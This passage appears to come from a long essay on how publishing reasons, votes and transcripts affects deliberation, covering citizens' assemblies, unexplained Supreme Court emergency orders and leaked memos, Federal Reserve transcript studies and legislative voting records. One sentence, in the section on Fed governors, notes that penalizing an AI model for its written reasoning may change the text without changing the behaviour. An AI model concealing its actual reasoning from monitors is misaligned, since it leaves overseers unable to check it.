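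The opponents also made a prediction that critics will be able to test later. They expected people excluded by the legal conditions to challenge those conditions as discriminatory until they were dropped one by one. If parliament or the courts widen access in the 2030s, readers will know that a minority warned of it in 2023. Supporters of wider access may regard the change as an improvement.

### Ireland and the French climate convention

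Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 members and a judge as chair, considered the country's constitutional ban on most abortions over five weekends in 2016 and 2017. Members voted by secret ballot, and 87 percent opposed keeping the ban in full. The assembly then voted separately on thirteen possible grounds for lawful abortion. Unlike the French opponents, the 13 percent who would have kept the ban did not get their own statement, but the report includes the arguments that campaigners on their side made to the assembly.

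The separate ballots made it easy to see where politicians did less than the assembly recommended. The assembly had backed abortion without restriction as to reason by 64 percent, for social and economic reasons by 72 percent, and for serious but non-fatal abnormalities in the fetus by 80 percent. A parliamentary committee accepted abortion on request up to twelve weeks but rejected the other two grounds. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban, and the law that followed kept close to the committee's limits. The committee had wanted only to delete the ban, but the government sided with the assembly, which had wanted to replace it with a clause giving parliament the power to legislate, and voters approved such a clause.

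The 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate worked from October 2019 to June 2020 on ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions fairly, and lawyers helped them turn many of their ideas into draft legal text. They adopted 149 proposals and rejected one, a 28-hour working week. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them directly by regulation. He then ruled out three of them, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and his government weakened many others.

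When members met again in February 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had taken up their proposals, and 2.5 for whether its decisions would bring France closer to its emissions target. Ministers counted most of the proposals as adopted at least in part, while critics who counted only those adopted unchanged reached a far lower figure. The members were judging how their own work had been treated, so their grades are not neutral. But anyone could compare the draft texts with the bill that followed, and critics could hold the president to his promise. That promise was much broader than it needed to be, which is the risk Schauer saw in giving general reasons.

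### One page for voters

Before Oregonians vote on a proposed law, organizers of the state's Citizens' Initiative Review recruit a panel of around twenty of them to match the state's population. The panel spends four or five days questioning both campaigns and independent experts. It then writes a one-page statement of its main factual findings and the best reasons on each side, which appears in the pamphlet that the state sends to voters.

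In Oregon's first official trial of such a panel, in 2010, members considered a ballot measure to lengthen minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. They opposed it 21 to 3, and their statement gave the vote count and each side's reasons. Voters passed the measure with 57 percent. The statement may still have worked well as a record, because voters could read the objections and disagree with them, though the result was a failure if the panel was supposed to settle the matter.

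A better test is whether people know more after reading a statement. A team led by the communication scholar John Gastil pooled survey experiments on thirteen reviews, in Oregon and in other states that had copied the idea. The researchers randomly assigned some of the 10,872 registered voters to read the panel's statement and others to a comparison group that did not, then asked them to judge factual claims about the measure, 82 in all. Because assignment was random, any consistent difference between the groups should come from reading the statement.

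Readers judged the claims more accurately on average. The gain was larger among people who already had faith in this kind of deliberation, which suggests that the statement's effect depends partly on trust in the people who wrote it. This is good evidence that a short text by ordinary citizens can inform strangers. It is weaker evidence about an actual election, where many voters never open that page. Early surveys found that only about half of Oregon's voters had heard of the review. Readers can also judge a claim correctly without having weighed the reasons on both sides.

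### Who writes the report and who acts on it

Critics of citizens' assemblies often say that the organizers are the real authors because they choose the experts, frame the questions and tidy the prose. In the end-of-life convention, facilitators ran the working groups, and a lawyer, a doctor and a government inspector of social services reviewed the text. Defenders reply that members voted on the proposals one at a time and then approved the whole document. Those votes are good evidence that members supported the conclusions, but a single vote on more than 170 pages shows little about whether they agreed with any particular sentence. AI tools that draft group statements raise the same difficulty. Organizers could address much of it by publishing successive drafts, as the Fed eventually does with the alternatives its staff prepare.

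Another complaint is that assemblies aim for consensus and so hide dissent. The climate convention is open to this criticism because its members voted on blocks of related measures. A member who disliked one measure in a popular block could not show that in the vote, so near-unanimous totals may have hidden much doubt. Members of the end-of-life convention, however, wrote that they had not sought consensus. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fin de vie* quotes the organizers promising, weeks before the convention ended, to preserve every shade of opinion. The problem therefore comes from how a particular assembly votes and writes its report, and organizers can correct it.

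It is harder to answer the objection that governments pick the recommendations they like and cite the assembly as support. Claire Thoury, who chaired the end-of-life convention's governance committee, accepted that politicians would decide. She was right to, since nobody had elected the members. But nothing obliged French ministers or deputies to explain why they preferred the 28 percent option to the 40 percent one. A US agency that gave no reason for such a choice could lose in court under the *Chenery* rule. Ireland's parliament came closer to requiring reasons when it set up its assembly in 2016. Its resolution committed the government to answer each recommendation in parliament and, if it accepted one, to give a timetable for any referendum.

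## Unexplained court orders compared with the private files behind them

The US Supreme Court sends decisions back to federal agencies that fail to explain them, but it often gives no reasons for its own emergency orders. Occasionally the justices' private memos become public years later, and outsiders can then compare what the Court announced with what its members told one another.

### How the emergency docket works

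A case normally takes months or years to reach the US Supreme Court, which then reads full briefs, hears argument and publishes a signed opinion. Someone who cannot wait can ask for a stay, which pauses a lower court's ruling or a government policy while the appeal continues, or for an injunction, which orders someone to do or stop doing something. These requests make up the emergency docket. The law professor William Baude named it the "shadow docket" in 2015, and others call it the interim docket.

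Each request goes first to the justice responsible for that part of the country, who can decide it alone or refer it to all nine. The full Court needs five votes to grant a stay. The justices are supposed to ask whether at least four of them, the number needed to take a case, would probably agree to hear this one later. They are also supposed to ask whether a majority might well reverse the lower court, and whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm without a stay. In close cases they weigh the harm to each side.

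A court may publish its decision as a single sentence. Hausmann (2026) reports in *Supreme Court swiftly rejects Trump administration bid to block California voters* that on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections, the Court refused to make California set aside ballots from more than 20,000 people whom the Trump administration suspected of not being citizens. The Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for that day gives no votes or reasons. The Court rejected another application on 3 December, and that day's order list notes that Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch dissented in part and would have granted one applicant's request. It doesn't explain why that applicant's case was different.

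In July 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that in the 2024–25 term the Court issued 63 substantive emergency orders and 56 signed decisions in argued cases. Emergency orders had not outnumbered signed decisions in any earlier term in its data, which begin in 2003. The count of 63 covers orders on requests for the full Court to intervene in the normal course of an appeal, and excludes procedural requests, death-penalty cases and most matters that one justice handled alone.

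ProPublica also found that only 17 percent of votes left any public trace, but it did not say which years the figure covers. The trace is usually a short note that a justice would have granted or denied the request. Written opinions are rarer, and most are dissents, so a study of only the visible votes will probably overrepresent dissenters.

Other counts include different sets of cases. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* (2026) covers a calendar year and excludes death-penalty and extradition cases, appeals from state courts and applications filed without a lawyer. The Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026) counts requests by the federal government, whether or not the Court granted them.

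| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | Substantive emergency orders | 2024–25 term | 63 |
| ProPublica | Signed decisions in argued cases | 2024–25 term | 56 |
| Bloomberg Law | Emergency orders, with the exclusions above | 20 January 2025 to 20 January 2026 | 55 |
| Bloomberg Law | Those about Trump administration policies | Same | 27, of which 21 favoured the administration |
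| Brennan Center | Federal government requests under Bush and Obama | January 2001 to January 2017 | 8 |
| Brennan Center | Federal government requests in Trump's second term | January 2025 to early March 2026 | 33 |

The administration's 78 percent success rate could mean that the majority favours this president. It could also mean that his lawyers bring only the cases they expect to win, as the law professor Richard Re told Bloomberg Law. Published reasons would help readers decide between these explanations by letting them check whether the Court applied the same test to everyone.

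### Wisconsin v. Moeck

Wisconsin tried Richard Moeck four times on charges that included sexual assault and robbery. The fourth trial ended in a conviction and a sentence of 161 years, but the state's courts threw out the conviction because retrying him had violated the ban on double jeopardy. In June 2005 Wisconsin asked the U.S. Supreme Court to keep him in custody while it prepared a petition for review. The Court agreed eight days later. Its one-paragraph order gave no vote count and noted no dissent, so a newspaper could easily have reported it as unanimous.

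Taraleigh Davis, who studies the emergency docket, found the memos behind the order in Justice John Paul Stevens's papers at the Library of Congress. Stevens was responsible for the region that includes Wisconsin, so he wrote first. He analysed the four trials over several pages and recommended letting Moeck go. Davis's *What really happens on the emergency docket* describes how Stevens's colleagues replied over the next two days.

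| Justice | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Grant | The state's petition might have some substance, and Moeck should stay in custody meanwhile |
| Rehnquist | Grant | None |
| O'Connor | Grant | None |
| Ginsburg | Grant | The case did not deserve review, but Kennedy thought review realistic and Moeck might flee |
| Souter | Deny | The Wisconsin court might be wrong, but he doubted he would vote to hear the case |
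| Breyer, Scalia, Thomas | Deny | None |
| Stevens | Deny, then grant | The case did not deserve review, but four colleagues wanted the stay and Moeck might flee |

Stevens's first vote made it five to four for releasing Moeck. At 11:45 a.m. on 10 June, although he had not changed his mind about the law, he told the others that he was switching, which made it five to four for keeping Moeck in prison.

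The five justices in the majority shared no reason that would satisfy the Court's own test for a stay. They might all have agreed that Moeck could flee, but a stay also requires a reasonable chance that the Court will take the case, and only Kennedy wrote anything to suggest that it should. Davis says at least three of the five expected the petition to fail, but the memos she quotes show this only for Ginsburg and Stevens. Souter also expected it to fail, but he was not one of the five because he had voted to deny the stay.

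Stevens may have felt that a stay with four supporters should not fail for lack of a fifth vote, since four votes are enough to take a case. But Ginsburg, one of the four, was herself relying on Kennedy's estimate. Two justices who thought the case unworthy of review therefore supplied the deciding votes, partly out of deference to colleagues. This differs from the doctrinal paradox, in which each judge has a complete view but the views do not combine into a consistent one, but an outsider who wants to know the court's reason is just as badly off.

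The Court refused to hear the case on 31 October, and Moeck was free within days, after almost five more months in prison. Davis finds it somewhat reassuring that the justices deliberated in writing at all, and the files show more care than the order suggests. But Moeck's lawyers could not have used the files. If they had known that the vote depended on the risk of flight, they could have offered conditions to reduce it.

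### The Clean Power Plan memos

In October 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency issued the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut carbon emissions from US power plants by about 32 percent from 2005 levels by 2030. Twenty-seven states sued, as did some businesses and unions. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the rule but scheduled argument for June 2016. On 9 February 2016 the Supreme Court paused it anyway. The public docket for *West Virginia, et al., Applicants v. Environmental Protection Agency, et al.* (2016) gives no reasons, but it lists Justices Ginsburg, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan as opposed, so the public could infer that the other five had voted for the stay.

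Ten years later The New York Times obtained seven memos by six of the justices and published them in *Read the Supreme Court's Shadow Papers* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote first, on 5 February 2016. He thought the challengers would probably win. The law required the agency to base its standards on the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency had always taken to mean equipment that a plant could install, such as scrubbers. Now the agency wanted utilities to replace coal plants with gas or renewable ones.

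Roberts also argued that a later ruling might come too late to matter. The day after the Court ruled against the agency's mercury rule in 2015, the agency announced that most power plants were already complying or close to it. The agency's head had since told the BBC that it was "baking" the Clean Power Plan into the system.

Stephen Breyer proposed denying the stay but inviting the challengers to apply again after the appeals court ruled or, in the states' case, if the agency refused them more time. He wrote that companies did not have to do anything until 2022, and that a stay might suggest the Court's view of the case too early. Elena Kagan added that such a stay would be unprecedented as far as she could tell, and that the government seemed to have the better legal argument.

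Sonia Sotomayor challenged the evidence of harm. Roberts had cited the agency's own computer model, which predicted that power plants would use 2 percent less coal in 2016. The agency said the model could not reliably forecast such short-term effects, and nobody had named a real plant in immediate danger of closing. Alito answered that the agency could not use the model to justify its rule and then reject it. He also feared that the Court's legitimacy would suffer if companies complied before it could rule.

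Kennedy settled the matter in three sentences, writing that the Court would grant a stay in four to six months "in any event" and that fairness to the parties favoured granting it now.

Critics said the Court had rushed to stop a president's climate policy. According to Davis, in *What the New York Times got wrong*, the newspaper's reporters called Roberts a "bulldozer" and said the justices had bypassed time-tested procedures. In *New York Times Shadow Docket Papers Show Flimsy Foundations*, the environmental lawyer David Doniger called the deliberations hurried. A Bloomberg Government commentary, *Shadow Docket Memos Reveal Uneven Reliance on Officials' Remarks* (2026), objected that Roberts refused to acknowledge how novel the stay was and ignored the harm to the government and the environment. Bloomberg's first charge is overstated, since Roberts conceded on 6 February that the request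 was "not typical", but the second accurately describes the memos.

Baude (2026), in *The Non-Scandalous Clean Power Plan Memos*, replied that careful observers had known nearly all of this since 2016. The votes were public, and the reasons in the memos were largely the challengers' arguments. Roberts wrote first because he was responsible for cases from Washington. Goldsmith (2026), in *The NYT and the 'Shadow Papers'*, agreed that the Court had done something new by halting a presidential program before the lower court had ruled. But he found no evidence in the documents that Roberts was angry, and pointed out that Roberts could not force Kennedy to agree and that Kennedy gave his own reason. Davis added that the procedure matched what she had seen in Stevens's files, which contain memos by Antonin Scalia that are ruder than any of these.

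Baude and Goldsmith are right that the memos reveal no misconduct. Still, Baude's observers in 2016 had made a good guess about the majority's reasons, and a guess commits nobody. Kennedy's reason in particular was open to challenge. The government could have replied that a careful ruling from the appeals court might change some minds, which is why Breyer and Sotomayor wanted to wait. (Kennedy also endorsed Roberts's recommendation, so he may have accepted most of Roberts's arguments too.)

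The lack of published reasons also made it harder to check whether the Court was consistent. In April 2026 Sotomayor said that some of her colleagues now see irreparable harm to the government whenever a court stops the executive from doing what it wants. None of the 2016 memos that favoured the stay mentions such harm, although the stay stopped a major federal rule. The law professor Jonathan Adler told Bloomberg Government (*Leaked Emergency Docket Memos Show Early Supreme Court Split*, 2026) that the justices all took this harm for granted, so had no need to discuss it. He may be right, but nobody can confirm that from the memos. A published opinion would have been more likely to address the point, and later litigants could have quoted it.

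The plan never took effect. The Court published its reasons for rejecting the agency's reading of the law only in 2022, in a later case about the same plan.

### An order that the Court had to explain later

In April 2025 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, barred the government from deporting people to countries not named in their removal orders unless they first had a chance to say they feared torture there. In May the government tried to send eight men to South Sudan at short notice. Murphy found that it had violated his injunction. He issued a second order requiring a proper hearing for the men, whom the government was by then holding at a US base in Djibouti.

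On 23 June the Supreme Court stayed the April injunction without giving reasons. Three justices dissented. The National Constitution Center could describe the vote only as "either a 6-3 or 5-3", because the order did not show whether all six other justices had taken part.

Sotomayor's dissent noted that the May order was not before the Court. According to the legal news site Above the Law, Murphy relied on this point the same day when he announced that the May order remained in force. He cited only the dissent, since the majority had written nothing he could cite. The government returned to the Court the next day and accused him of defiance.

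The Court answered on 3 July with an unsigned opinion of under three pages, *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.* (2025), and explained that a judge cannot use a second order to enforce an injunction that a higher court has suspended. Kagan had opposed the stay in June and still thought it wrong, but felt she had to agree on this point. The government then deported the men.

If the Court had included one sentence about the second order in June, it would probably have prevented ten days of litigation. The July opinion still did not explain why the Court had granted the stay. The government had argued that Murphy could not grant relief to a whole class of people, that he had no power to hear the individuals' claims, and that the migrants had no right to notice anyway. The reason mattered because each migrant might still have won alone if the first argument had persuaded the majority,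 but none could have won if the last one had. Sotomayor complained that the Court was "tasking the lower courts with inventing a rationale".

The winning side can also invent a reason for an unexplained order. In another 2025 case, the Court let the government dismiss Education Department staff while a lawsuit continued, without publishing its reasons. Most of the legal issues were procedural, but the Brennan Center reports that the education secretary said the Court had "confirmed" the president's ultimate authority to go ahead.

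### Why justices defend brief orders

Justice Amy Coney Barrett said in 2025 that writing full opinions in these cases "risks a lock-in effect", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Interim Docket" or "Shadow Docket"* (2026). She meant that justices who publish a view early, after limited briefing, may find it hard to abandon that view when the case returns for full argument. Schauer's theory of commitment supports her concern, since a hurried reason affects more cases the more general it is.

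Breyer had a similar worry in 2016, but he used it to argue against granting the stay at all. Roberts replied that every stay suggests a view of the merits, because the test requires one. His reply weakens the case for withholding reasons, since everyone can already infer from an unexplained order which side is ahead. Such an order still reveals less than an opinion would, and so leaves the justices freer to change their grounds.

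The Brennan Center suggests that the Court could label its reasons as preliminary. That would help the justices more than lower courts. Gorsuch has written that the reasoning in emergency decisions binds lower judges, so preliminary reasons could control hundreds of cases before the Court revisited them. But his rule also makes unexplained orders more harmful, because lower judges have to follow reasoning they cannot read.

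Other defences address why the Court acts so often rather than its lack of explanation. Alito told critics that the parties, not the justices, file the applications. Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the country often needs one answer on whether a new policy applies during years of litigation, and that the Supreme Court should usually give it. Clarence Thomas blamed aggressive litigants and sweeping lower-court injunctions, but admitted that the Court's way of handling emergencies "is not a thorough way".

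*Moeck* suggests a better defence than any of these. Five justices with different reasons had only days to act, which might not have been enough time to negotiate a joint opinion. But they could have published the votes and a sentence from anyone who wished to explain, since most of them had already written that much. The Shadow Docket Sunlight Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require both the votes and a written explanation for many such orders. The votes would be much easier to supply than the explanations. According to the Congressional Research Service, some commentators think the Court now explains its emergency rulings more than it used to. It still left some unexplained in late 2026.

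### What private files can and cannot establish

A single case from the private files is enough to show that an order without noted dissents need not be unanimous, so researchers who count silent justices as part of the majority will sometimes be wrong. One case cannot show how often this happens, and although Davis says Stevens's papers contain many more cases like *Moeck*, she gives no count. She also chose *Moeck* because it illustrates her point.

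Files also reach the public late and incomplete. Davis read the *Moeck* memos more than twenty years after the order, too late to help anyone involved. The leaked 2016 set contains nothing from Scalia, Thomas or Ginsburg. In every case Davis examined in Stevens's papers, each participating justice had circulated at least a line, so some of the 2016 memos are probably missing. A leaker may also choose which documents to pass on.

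The dates on private memos can be misleading. Sotomayor's memo is dated 16 February, a week after the order went against her, but she apparently wrote it before the order, since Alito responded to her by name in his memo of 7 February. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Substance of the Clean Power Plan Memos* (2026) gives the likely explanation, that the date on her document updated automatically when someone printed it.

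The harder problem is that memos also give only stated reasons, which may differ from a justice's actual ones. The Volokh Conspiracy praises Roberts's private writing as more authentic than his majority opinions, yet also describes the exchange as a race to persuade Kennedy. A justice who needs a colleague's vote has a motive to leave out anything that might lose it. The law professor Gregory Magarian, a former clerk to Stevens, told Bloomberg Government that the liberal justices may have kept their tone mild in the hope of winning a fifth vote. Stevens's last memo in *Moeck* is better evidence of his actual reasons, because he was explaining a vote against his own recommendation and no longer had anyone to persuade.

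Publishing the files may also change what justices put in them. Stephanie Barclay, a law professor who clerked for Gorsuch, told Bloomberg Government that justices cannot deliberate candidly if anyone with access can leak a tentative view. A leak differs from a scheduled release decades later, when most of the people who wrote the files have retired or died. But if she is right, future archives will be less informative than Stevens's. Economists have studied this risk at the Federal Reserve, whose officials learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public.

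## What changed when minutes, transcripts and votes were published

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, told Congress in 1993 that members of the Federal Open Market Committee needed to try out half-formed ideas. He feared that if they knew the public would read the transcripts, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*). Barclay later made much the same prediction about leaked memos. Supporters of publication, by contrast, expected members to prepare better. Economists have developed both predictions and tested them on the Fed's own transcripts.

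### Two predictions about people who know they are being watched

Both predictions assume that committee members care whether outsiders think they are competent. In the standard model of the discipline effect, people work harder when others can see more clearly what they produce. For a central banker, that mostly means spending more time studying the economy between meetings.

The conformity effect arises because disagreement makes everyone involved look worse. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models this with a three-person committee, but two people are enough to show how it works. Suppose half of all officials are good and always read the economy correctly, the other half are right only half the time, and none of them knows which kind he is. Two good officials will always agree, while any other pair will agree half the time. An outsider who never learns who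 was right should put the chance that a given official is good at 60 percent if the two agree and 33 percent if they don't. An official who hears a colleague speak first therefore has a reason to echo her even when his own reading differs.

Other models predict that officials who know how good they are may instead exaggerate, taking unusual positions to look confident. In all these models, the pressure is greatest on newcomers, because outsiders have already formed their opinions of veterans.

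### The transcripts that members did not know about

Fed staff had taped the Committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes, and didn't know that typed transcripts remained in the files. Most members found out in October 1993, when Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. According to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*, the existence of 17 years of transcripts surprised even many of the Fed's top officials. The Fed soon agreed to release the old transcripts after five years, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

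This gave researchers a natural experiment. Until October 1993 nearly all members spoke believing that nobody outside would read their words, but from November they could expect the public to read them eventually. The change came from outside pressure, not from dissatisfaction with how the Committee debated.

Hansen and colleagues compared meetings in the four years before the discovery with meetings in the four years after it. They followed only the 19 members serving at the time, so that new appointees could not affect the results. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used a topic model for their other measures. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as words about inflation or trade, and estimates how much of each speech belongs to each group. This let them measure how wide a range of topics a member covered and how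 closely her topics matched her colleagues'. The economist Ellen Meade had already noted from the transcripts who disagreed with Greenspan's proposals, so they could also estimate how closely a member's choice of topics resembled that of someone about to disagree.

They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members first describe the economy, mostly from prepared remarks, and then discuss policy, which under Greenspan meant reacting to the chair's proposal.

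In the policy discussion, the average member spoke 30 percent more words after 1993 but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. This suggests that members were reading from scripts. But the economy also changed, and staff began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections. A well-known formula for setting interest rates, published in 1993, may also have made central bankers everywhere more technical.

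Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected all members equally, such as a recession or a new editing policy. The table gives the change after 1993 for a newcomer relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

| Measure | Discussing the economy | Discussing policy |
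|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Share of speech on data | +24% | No clear change |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | Lower | Higher on one of three measures |
| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more and brought new subjects to the first discussion, as the discipline effect predicts. In the second discussion, they asked fewer questions, interrupted less and stayed closer to the group, as the conformity effect predicts.

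To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whose topics other members later took up. A member scored higher if the colleagues who took up her topics were themselves influential. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, and their influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 percent relative to veterans, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The argument is that colleagues would have found less worth taking up in newcomers' speeches if the newcomers had mainly been hiding their views. The researchers concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect.

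That is a reasonable inference, but it depends on influence being a sign of information. Colleagues may also have followed newcomers because prepared speeches are easier to respond to, or newcomers may have become better at guessing what Greenspan would raise next.

The evidence on numbers is also less secure than it looks. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. The estimated rise in newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5 percent, almost the same as for the actual date, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The share of speech on data fell in the same check, which supports their reading. They do not claim that US monetary policy improved.

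### Whether members argued less

Meade and Stasavage had used the same natural experiment earlier, in *The cost of central bank transparency*, and reached a gloomier conclusion. Members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposals after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions. In their analysis, the release of transcripts did not affect votes, as expected, because the Fed already published votes before 1993. Swank and colleagues' counts from the same data show that voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's rate proposal 48 times out of 325 (15 percent) in 1989–1992 and 27 times out of 320 (8 percent) in 1994–1997.

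FOMC members sometimes argued for one policy and voted for another, but far less often than first reported. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, originally found that 28 percent of voters voiced disagreement on interest rates between 1989 and 1997, while only 7.5 percent of votes were dissents. A later correction cut the 28 percent to 11.8 percent.

Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, were not persuaded that transcripts caused the fall in disagreement. They point out that disagreement was already low, new members were more moderate, and Greenspan may have worked harder to win agreement. To see whether members gave reasons, they searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for a list of words and phrases typical of reasoning. These appeared in 14.3 percent of sentences before the change and 18.6 percent after it, but the rise began in 1987,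 when Greenspan became chair. Once they controlled for who was chair and several other factors, the release of transcripts had no significant effect either way.

These findings are compatible, because a member can give good reasons for agreeing with the chair. Word counts also can't show whether a reason persuaded the speaker herself or was prepared for future readers. Gardner and Woolley's result is evidence against Greenspan's fear that members would stop reasoning together, but it is weak evidence about whether they held back objections.

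The evidence for conformity is also incomplete. Hansen and colleagues applied their comparison of newcomers and veterans to Meade's record of who disagreed and found no significant difference, though the estimate was in the expected direction. Conformity probably increased, but the effect looks modest, and the best evidence for it comes from indirect measures or from comparisons over time that other changes could have affected.

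*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) extended the analysis to 5,570 recommendations made between 1970 and 2008. It compared the Fed's governors, whom the US president appoints to its Board in Washington, with the presidents of its twelve regional banks. Disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among governors, from 29 percent, and by about 4 points among regional presidents. The regional presidents also began to respond more to unemployment in their own districts, perhaps because they had a local audience in mind.

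The study then tries to estimate whether members gave better advice, which the other studies could not do. In its model, members who want to look like experts suppress their personal leanings towards high or low rates. It finds that when transcripts were public, members recommended the right policy more often overall, giving better advice in recessions but worse advice in booms. However, the researchers had no independent list of right answers, so they used the model to infer what the economy needed from staff forecasts and the members' own recommendations. A mistake that the whole Committee shared could therefore count as correct.

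Even if members did become less candid, this may have changed few decisions at the time. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the final decision follows the chair's preferred change in rates almost one for one, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. Discussion still influences how the Committee frames its options and explains its choice.

### Where the governors' disagreements went

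Governors cast 16 dissenting votes in 1989–1992 and 2 in 1994–1997, according to Swank and colleagues, and their spoken disagreements fell from 17 to 5. Governors continued to dissent rarely in later years. Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020), in *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, report that governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but that regional presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissents after 1993. Governors' dissents therefore fell from about five or six a year to four in total over the twenty years after 1993, while regional presidents' fell only from about four or five a year to between three and four.

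Publishing transcripts cannot explain this in any simple way, because the votes were already public. Swank and colleagues suggest that governors began to settle their differences before meetings. In their model, members who know that outsiders will read the transcript first hold an unrecorded meeting and then present a united front. Governors could do this easily because they worked in the same building, while the regional presidents worked in twelve different cities.

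Greenspan had warned that publication would encourage private conversations before meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later wrote that the Board met the day before each Committee meeting, without the regional presidents, and that its members questioned one another much more freely there. His account shows that real debate took place outside the transcribed meetings, but he joined after 1993, so he could not say whether earlier governors had done the same. The change in governors' votes might also have come from new appointees who agreed with Greenspan more often.

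Calomiris and Mamaysky state as fact that governors negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. They may be right, but the voting pattern they cite would look the same if governors had simply come to agree. When Hansen and colleagues left the governors out of their analysis, their main results became stronger, which suggests that private meetings among governors did not create the difference they found between newcomers and veterans. The test cannot show how much of the governors' own argument had moved elsewhere, because transcripts record only what people said in the room. Developers who penalize an AI model for what it writes in its reasoning have a similar problem, since they may change the text without changing the behaviour.

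If publication did move the argument into private meetings, the public may be worse off than under secrecy. In Swank and colleagues' model, a private meeting of all members just reproduces the old closed meeting. A private meeting of only some members can be worse, because they fix their position before hearing what the others know, although outsiders gain a little from seeing where the two groups differ.

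The same uncertainty applies to using dissents to measure how varied a committee's views are. Lacker (2024), in *Governance and Diversity*, treats the scarcity of dissents at the Fed, together with officials' increasingly similar public statements, as strong evidence that their views had become less diverse. The September 2020 transcript suggests more caution, since Mester voted for a text she would not have chosen.

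### Legislators who have someone to answer to

Unlike central bankers, who mostly risk their reputations, legislators can lose their seats. Two studies of legislatures suggest that the effect of publicity depends on who can remove the legislators.

Delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly question ministers in televised sessions. In an experiment reported in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran chose 144 delegates at random and had an online newspaper profile each one's activity in the assembly. On average, the profiles made no difference to how delegates behaved. But in provinces where more people used the internet, delegates with profiles questioned ministers less than similar delegates without them and were less likely to win re-election.

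The likely reason is that the Communist Party controls who may stand for the assembly. A delegate who embarrassed a minister had more to fear from officials than to gain from voters, and the profile made her easier to notice. Because the researchers assigned the profiles at random, the average result is strong evidence. The result for provinces with more internet access is less certain. Those provinces also tend to be richer and more urban, so something other than internet access might explain the difference.

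Members of Switzerland's upper house voted by show of hands until 2014, when the chamber introduced electronic voting and began to publish each member's position in certain votes, including the final vote on every bill. The earlier votes were public, because cameras filmed the sessions, but anyone who wanted a member's voting record had to compile it from the recordings. Christine Benesch, Monika Bütler and Katharina Hofer did this for *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting* (2018), using the lower house, which already published its members' votes, as a comparison.

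After the change, members of the upper house voted with their party's majority more often. Party leaders were probably among those who read the new lists most closely. This need not be bad for voters, since many choose a candidate because of her party and may want her to follow its line. But it makes a published vote a less reliable guide to what a member privately thinks.

Bentham expected publicity to let the public supervise officials. In both countries, it also seems to have helped parties supervise their own members. European governments had a related concern when they ended renewable terms for judges at the European Court of Human Rights.

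### What central banks publish now

The three largest Western central banks have made different choices about how much of this risk to accept.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Named, same day | Named, same day | Not published |
| Summary of discussion | After three weeks, without names | Same day, with a short statement from each member since November 2025 | After about four weeks, without names |
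| Word-for-word record | Whole meeting, after about five years | Final policy meeting only, after eight years | None; formal minutes after 30 years |

The European Central Bank withholds votes partly to protect the heads of national central banks from pressure to vote for what suits their own country. The American evidence gives this worry some support, since regional presidents paid more attention to local unemployment once they knew that outsiders would read their words. But when the bank cut rates in June 2025, its president, Christine Lagarde, told reporters that one member had not supported the decision. She gave no name, but the press soon identified Robert Holzmann of Austria. This was arguably worse than either full secrecy or a signed dissent, because readers learned who had objected without getting his explanation.

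The Bank of England tries to get the discipline of publication without the conformity. Its committee members first debate freely, then explain their positions at a later meeting, often from prepared remarks. The Bank publishes a transcript of only the later meeting. Hansen and colleagues approve of this design because members have done their thinking by then, so publication can improve their arguments without making the earlier debate timid. The drawback is that historians will not be able to read the earlier debate, in which a member might have changed her mind.

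Publishing votes has not made the Bank's committee noticeably timid. In August 2025, four members wanted to cut rates by a quarter of a point, four wanted no change and Alan Taylor wanted a half-point cut. No option had a majority, so the committee voted twice for the first time, and Taylor switched to the smaller cut. The minutes reported both rounds, so readers could see that he had settled for his second choice. Publishing only the final five-to-four vote would have hidden that, just as Stevens's switch in *Moeck* stayed hidden for two decades.

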